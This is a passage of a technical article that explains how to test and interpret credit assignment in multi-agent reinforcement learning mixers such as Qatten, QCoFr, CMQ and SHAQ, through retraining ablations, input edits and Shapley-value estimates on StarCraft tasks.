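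If the win rate stays the same, the learned weights were not needed on that map. A head may still measurably follow cooldown, but that would not explain why the team wins. If the win rate falls, unequal weights helped in training, but the drop would not show which feature was responsible or that the heads divided the work in any particular way.

The test needs a map on which the methods can differ, such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z or a SMACv2 battle, and more runs than usual. Suppose the win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, which is too wide to confirm the 11-point lead that Qatten originally had on 5m_vs_6m. With 20 runs of each, the margin falls to about 6 points. Both versions also need the same amount of tuning, since settings chosen for Qatten could disadvantage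 the equal-weight version.

### Retraining without cooldown in the keys

To test a feature such as cooldown, the reader can delete its column from the key input and retrain the network. No head can then compare two units directly by their cooldowns. The state term and the head weights still receive cooldown, so if the win rate falls, the change to the attention weights is the likely cause.

A win rate that stays the same is harder to interpret. Cooldown may not help the heads, or other inputs may have replaced it. The query still receives the full state, including each unit's cooldown. If agent 3 has just fired and is the leftmost unit, the query network could respond by favouring units on the left, which would raise agent 3's weight without using its cooldown in the key. Removing cooldown from the query input as well prevents this, while c(s) and the head weights still have access to it.

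Deleting a column also makes the key matrix smaller, which could affect training slightly. A better control is to keep the column but fill it with cooldowns from another battle, as in the test for timing.

A clear fall in the win rate would show that access to cooldown in the keys helps training, but not that head 1 of the original network used cooldown, because retraining produces a different network with different heads.

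### Retraining with fixed queries

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) ran a similar retraining test on an agent that plays Atari games. Its four attention heads divide their weights among 540 image locations, using queries that come from the agent's memory. For comparison, they trained agents with learned queries that stayed the same at every time step. Performance fell clearly on six of seven games, and the median score dropped from 541% to 275% on a scale based on human play. Performance improved on the seventh game, Seaquest, where enemies appear in a very regular pattern.

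In Qatten, a fixed query would give each head one set of feature coefficients for the whole battle. If the win rate did not fall, a reader could use this mixer in place of the original and describe each head on 5m_vs_6m with four numbers. A claim that a head gives more weight to agents with a high cooldown would then be true or false regardless of the state. If the win rate fell, the heads would need different coefficients in different states, and any description of a head would have to say which states it covers.

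### Editing one unit's cooldown

Retraining shows whether a component helps, but finding out what the original network's heads do requires intervening on that network. One can take a saved state, change one unit's cooldown in the key input while keeping the query and all the agent values fixed, and record the attention weights and Q_tot.

In the three-agent example without head weights, head 1 scores agents by cooldown and the agent values are 4, 2 and 1. Raising agent 1's cooldown from 0 to 1 raises its weight from 0.21 to 0.42 and Q_tot from 5.12 to 5.60.

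There are three possible results, and each should be checked over many states:

- The weights do not change. The head does not compare units by cooldown, so any correlation between the two must have another source.
- The weights change but Q_tot hardly does. The head uses cooldown, but this makes little difference to the team value, perhaps because the agent values are similar or the head weight is small.
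- Both change. Cooldown affects the team value through that head.

Comparing the change in Q_tot with the typical training error, |y − Q_tot|, helps show how much the edit matters to training. If errors are usually about 0.5 and the edit moves Q_tot by 0.01, the effect is real but too small to matter much. Repeating the edit on untrained mixers shows how much of the effect comes from training.

The reader can then make the same change in the full state. Any additional effect comes through the query, the head weights or c(s). Editing the state takes more care because it can contain related information, such as each unit's last action. Changing only the cooldown could create a unit that has just attacked but has a cooldown of zero, which may never occur in training.

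Mott and colleagues made a comparable edit to an agent's input during play. They inserted a fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot did not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. The same kind of edit to a mixer's input can change only the team value.

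### Suppressing small weights

Mott and colleagues also tested whether the dark areas of their attention maps mattered. While a trained agent played, they set every weight below a chosen fraction of the head's largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. In four games, fractions up to 0.1 did not worsen the agent's performance. This is good evidence that the agent did not depend on information from the many locations with very small weights.

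The test has no direct counterpart for a mixer, because the agents act without it. Suppressing the mixer's largest weights would leave the win rate unchanged, as would suppressing the smallest. An unchanged win rate, which was informative for the Atari agent, would therefore not be evidence about Qatten.

The threshold could affect the win rate if it applied throughout training. For example, a head that uses only unit type on 3s5z_vs_3s6z might put a weight of 0.31 on each Stalker and 0.015 on each Zealot. A threshold of 0.1 would remove all five Zealots. If the agent values are 4 for Stalkers and 2 for Zealots, the head's output would change only from 3.85 to 4. The effect on learning would be larger, because the Zealots' values would no longer receive any correction through that head. If every head had the same preference, the Zealots could learn only if the agents shared a network, and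 then only from corrections to the Stalkers' values. A lower win rate in this test would show that weights too small to see on a heat map still matter in training. An unchanged win rate would suggest that a reader can safely ignore them.

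## Methods that expose contributions or concepts more directly

Some questions about a team cannot be answered from Qatten's attention weights, even with careful testing. Within one state, the team value has one term per agent, so no number in the mixer belongs to a pair of agents. The keys contain features such as health and cooldown, so no feature coefficient corresponds to a broader idea such as "retreating". An agent's total weight is also not the same as its contribution. Other methods address these questions directly, but most require training a different team.

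### Which agents matter together?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, built a mixer called QCoFr that gives credit to groups of agents as well as to individuals. It uses continued fractions, which have further fractions in their denominators. Xu and colleagues call each one a ladder. A ladder of depth 2 computes

f(Q) = 1 / (w₁ · Q + 1 / (w₂ · Q))

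where Q is the list of agent values, and w₁ and w₂ each contain one learned weight per agent. Deeper ladders continue the pattern. The team value is

Q_tot = Σ_k α_k f_k(Q)

where a softmax over the ladders produces the weights α_k from the game state and a compressed summary of the agents' memories.

Each ladder can be written as a power series in the agent values. The coefficient of Q_3 Q_4 belongs to agents 3 and 4 as a pair, and the coefficient of Q_1 Q_3 Q_4 to agents 1, 3 and 4 as a trio. A group's credit is the average of its coefficients over the ladders, weighted by α_k. These weights come from a softmax, so group credits depend on a softmax too. Different sets of ladders can also give the same average, just as different heads can give the same total weights.

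A ladder of depth d needs only n × d weights for n agents. NA²Q gives each group its own term, so covering every group would take 31 terms for five agents and 1,023 for ten. In practice it leaves out the larger groups. QCoFr avoids training a separate term for each group, but the number of credits to read still grows quickly. The QCoFr paper shows only the five largest credits for one example at depth 4.

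The formula has a problem with pairs. Suppose w₁ · Q is 0.1 Q_1 and w₂ · Q is Q_2. The ladder is then

f = Q_2 / (1 + 0.1 Q_1 Q_2) = Q_2 − 0.1 Q_1 Q_2² + …

and the coefficient of Q_1 Q_2 is zero. This happens in every ladder of this form, because reversing the sign of all the agent values reverses the sign of f, which rules out products of an even number of values. Adding constants to the linear functions would allow pair terms. So would expanding around agent values other than zero, but the credits would then depend on the chosen point. Around zero, for example, the product Q_1 Q_2 is purely a pair term. Around Q_1 = Q_2 = 1, it gives each agent alone as much credit as the pair.

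The same ladder can also break Individual-Global-Max. If Q_2 is 2, raising Q_1 from 0 to 5 lowers f from 2 to 1. Xu and colleagues try to prevent this by making every layer's output positive, but all the numbers in this example are already positive. This failure may matter little for winning, since QCoFr did about as well or slightly better on three maps when they relaxed the condition.

Experiments compared QCoFr with nine other methods on six SMAC maps, three SMACv2 tasks and two tasks in level-based foraging, a grid world where agents collect food. QCoFr did best on most of the StarCraft tasks. A version whose ladders each took only one agent's value did much worse on a map with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, which is evidence that joint terms help a team learn.

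The evidence that the credits are correct is weaker. In one frame from 5m_vs_6m, two pairs firing at the same enemy had credits of 3.884 and 3.339, while a badly hurt Marine that had withdrawn had 0.552. In a second example, from 3s_vs_5z, the highest individual credit went to a Stalker that was drawing four enemies away. Neither example has a known correct answer. Level-based foraging could supply one, because agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. If an item of level 3 needs agents of levels 1 and 2, the pair that matters is known in advance. Xu and colleagues report only the returns from that task.

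### Which concept is in use?

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a network compute its output from a small set of concepts, ideally ones that people understand. Someone who sees a wrong concept can correct it and watch the output change. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put such a layer with 16 concepts into a mixer called CMQ. For each concept k:

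1. The mixer turns the game state into two lists of numbers, one representing the concept's presence and the other its absence.
2. A small network uses both lists to estimate the probability p_k that the concept is present.
3. The mixer calculates two weighted sums of the agent values, Q_k⁺ for presence and Q_k⁻ for absence, and blends them into p_k Q_k⁺ + (1 − p_k) Q_k⁻.
4. A softmax over the concepts gives this blend a weight α_k.

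The team value is the weighted sum of the blends plus a term that depends only on the state.

An edit sets p_k to 0 or 1. For example, if Q_k⁺ is 4, Q_k⁻ is 2 and p_k is 0.1, the blend of Q_k⁺ and Q_k⁻ is 2.2. Setting p_k to 1 raises it to 4. The edit can also change α_k, because the softmax uses a blend of the two lists from step 1.

Such an edit shows only how Q_tot depends on the concept. It cannot correct a mistake in battle, because the agents act without the mixer.

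The concepts also have no names. Ge and colleagues call each concept "a supervised vector" in the abstract, but the training loss is only the squared error in Q_tot, and they later describe the learned structure as arising "without supervision". They explain how an expert would correct a concept but do not define any concept for the expert to judge.

They measured returns and win rates, but not the effect of an edit. Their interpretation rests on a plot that groups similar concept vectors and a heat map of one randomly chosen active concept in a 2s3z battle. Agent 5's contribution was high while its health was falling and strongly negative after it died, when it no longer had a choice of action.

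Sun and colleagues did measure the effects of editing concepts. Their concepts are inside each agent's own network, where an edit can change what the agent does. To label the concepts, they measured how strongly each one affected the network's reconstruction of each part of the observation, then matched every part to a different concept. On 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers face five Zealots, they fixed one concept at a time as absent or present and played 10 battles per setting. The unedited team won all 10 of its battles. The table shows six of the 11 labelled concepts.

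| Label of edited concept | Win rate, fixed as absent | Win rate, fixed as present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Unit type | 80% | 70% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The largest drops are far too big to be due to chance, so the team relies on those concepts. The smallest may be noise, since a team that wins 80% of its battles has an 11% chance of winning ten in a row.

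The edits do not show that the labels are right. The matching assigns a concept to every part of the observation, however weak the link. All the allies on this map are Stalkers and all the enemies are Zealots, so a unit-type concept has little variation to track. A direct test would change only enemy 3 in the observation and check whether its concept responds more than the others. The closest evidence is a plot of one battle, in which the activation of the enemy 1 concept fell as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when it died.

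### How much did an agent contribute?

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) builds the Shapley value, an agent's average marginal contribution, into training. SQDDPG, by several of the same researchers, had already done this. SHAQ's team value is Σ_i δ_i Q_i, where Q_i is agent i's value and δ_i is 1 when agent i takes its own best action. For other actions, a network estimates δ_i from Q_i and the average values of randomly sampled groups of teammates.

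In a test battle, every agent takes its best action, so SHAQ's team value is a plain sum, as in VDN. SHAQ's theory gives all agents equal credit when they all act optimally, whatever their roles. Its credits therefore cannot show whether the Medivac contributed more than a Marine in a well-played battle. They are more useful for finding agents that acted badly.

According to the same theory, an agent that adds nothing should get zero credit. This conflicts with equal credit, because an equal share of a positive team value is positive. Wang and colleagues include offsets to allow for such agents, but their conditions make every offset zero, because no offset can be negative and the offsets, each multiplied by a positive factor, must sum to zero.

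Wang and colleagues checked the credits on example frames, with random actions mixed in to produce mistakes. In a predator–prey game, two agents capturing a prey had credits of 4.29 and 4.06. Two that stood beside a prey without capturing it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. In a battle between teams of three Marines, a Marine that was out of range and facing away from the enemy had a credit of 0.84, which they treat as close to zero. The order is plausible, but they chose the frames and had no correct values to compare with.

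Estimating values for many groups can make training unstable. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to avoid this by training credits to satisfy the rules that define the Shapley value, instead of calculating the credits group by group.

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) removed agents after training, without changing the training itself. For each agent, they drew a random group that included it, played one episode with the agent and one without, and recorded the difference in team reward. They repeated this M times and averaged the differences to estimate the agent's Shapley value.

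They tested this against answers known in advance. Three predators with speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 chased a prey, and the faster predators caught it more often and had higher Shapley values. When the researchers varied the speed of a single predator, its value rose with its speed. The estimates differed by about 8% from values calculated using every possible group, except for the slowest predator, where a small error came to 53% because the value was so close to zero.

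In a second task, six agents harvested apples, and one of them had an estimated value near zero. When Heuillet and colleagues removed that agent, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values barely changed, as expected from the estimate.

The result depends on what replaces a missing agent. In the apple task, using a replacement that does nothing and using one that acts at random gave values that differed by 73 reward units on average, which is close to a useful agent's share of the total (450 / 5 = 90). Heuillet and colleagues prefer the idle replacement because random actions can do damage, such as killing apple trees. In StarCraft, even an idle unit can absorb enemy fire, so an idle replacement would understate the value of a Medivac that serves as a shield. *MACIE* (2025) has missing agents follow a baseline policy, which the user must still choose.

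The method requires 2Mn episodes for n agents. With five agents and M = 1,000, this meant running 10,000 episodes, which took about 10 hours on a six-core processor. The values are averages over many episodes, so they cannot explain a single battle or action.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures agents' contributions using only their policies, without rewards or value estimates. The method takes the actions the agents chose at one time step and applies them one at a time in a random order. After each action, it recalculates the action probabilities of the agents still to act. The acting agent gets credit if those agents become more certain what to do. For example, if a teammate's probabilities change from 0.2 for each of five actions to 0.8 for one and 0.05 for each of the others,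 the entropy falls from 1.61 to 0.78, and the credit is 0.83. A second score measures whether the agents would act alike in each other's positions.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared these credits with changes in learned value functions, because greater certainty does not always mean greater success. In a foraging task where three agents must surround an apple and load it together, greater certainty generally went with higher value. In a game of tag, an approaching predator made the prey more certain, probably because fleeing was the obvious choice, but lowered its value. In simulated football, the two measures matched only partly. The value functions are a useful reference, but they are learned estimates rather than known contributions.

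### Cost, retraining and what the methods describe

| Method | What it describes | New training | Main cost | Best check of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatten's attention weights | agents, and features through the coefficients | no | one pass through the mixer | heat maps of two battles |
| QCoFr, Xu and colleagues | groups of agents | yes | training, then expanding the ladders | example frames |
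| CMQ, Ge and colleagues | unnamed concepts | yes | training | one heat map |
| Concepts in each agent, Sun and colleagues | concepts matched to features | yes | training, then 10 battles per edit | win rates after edits |
| SHAQ, Wang and colleagues | agents | yes | training with sampled groups | example frames |
| Removal, Heuillet and colleagues | agents | no | 2Mn episodes | known speeds; removing an idle agent |
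| Policy-only credit, Selmonaj and colleagues | effects on other agents | no | replaying each step in different orders | learned value functions |

A method that needs new training explains the new team, not one that someone trained earlier with Qatten.

Most of these methods describe agents, but a claim about cooldown is about a feature. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses features with a second network trained to predict how much each feature of the state contributes to an action's probability or to the expected return. The same approach could estimate cooldown's contribution to the team value, Q_tot, although cooldown's links with other features would complicate the result.

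Removing agents is the easiest of these methods to apply to a team already trained with Qatten, because it needs only the agents and the game. The policy-only method assumes that agents choose actions probabilistically, while Qatten's agents take the action with the highest value. A softmax could turn agent values into probabilities, but the result would depend on the arbitrary scale of those values. Values of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling both values changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, although the agent would still choose the same action.
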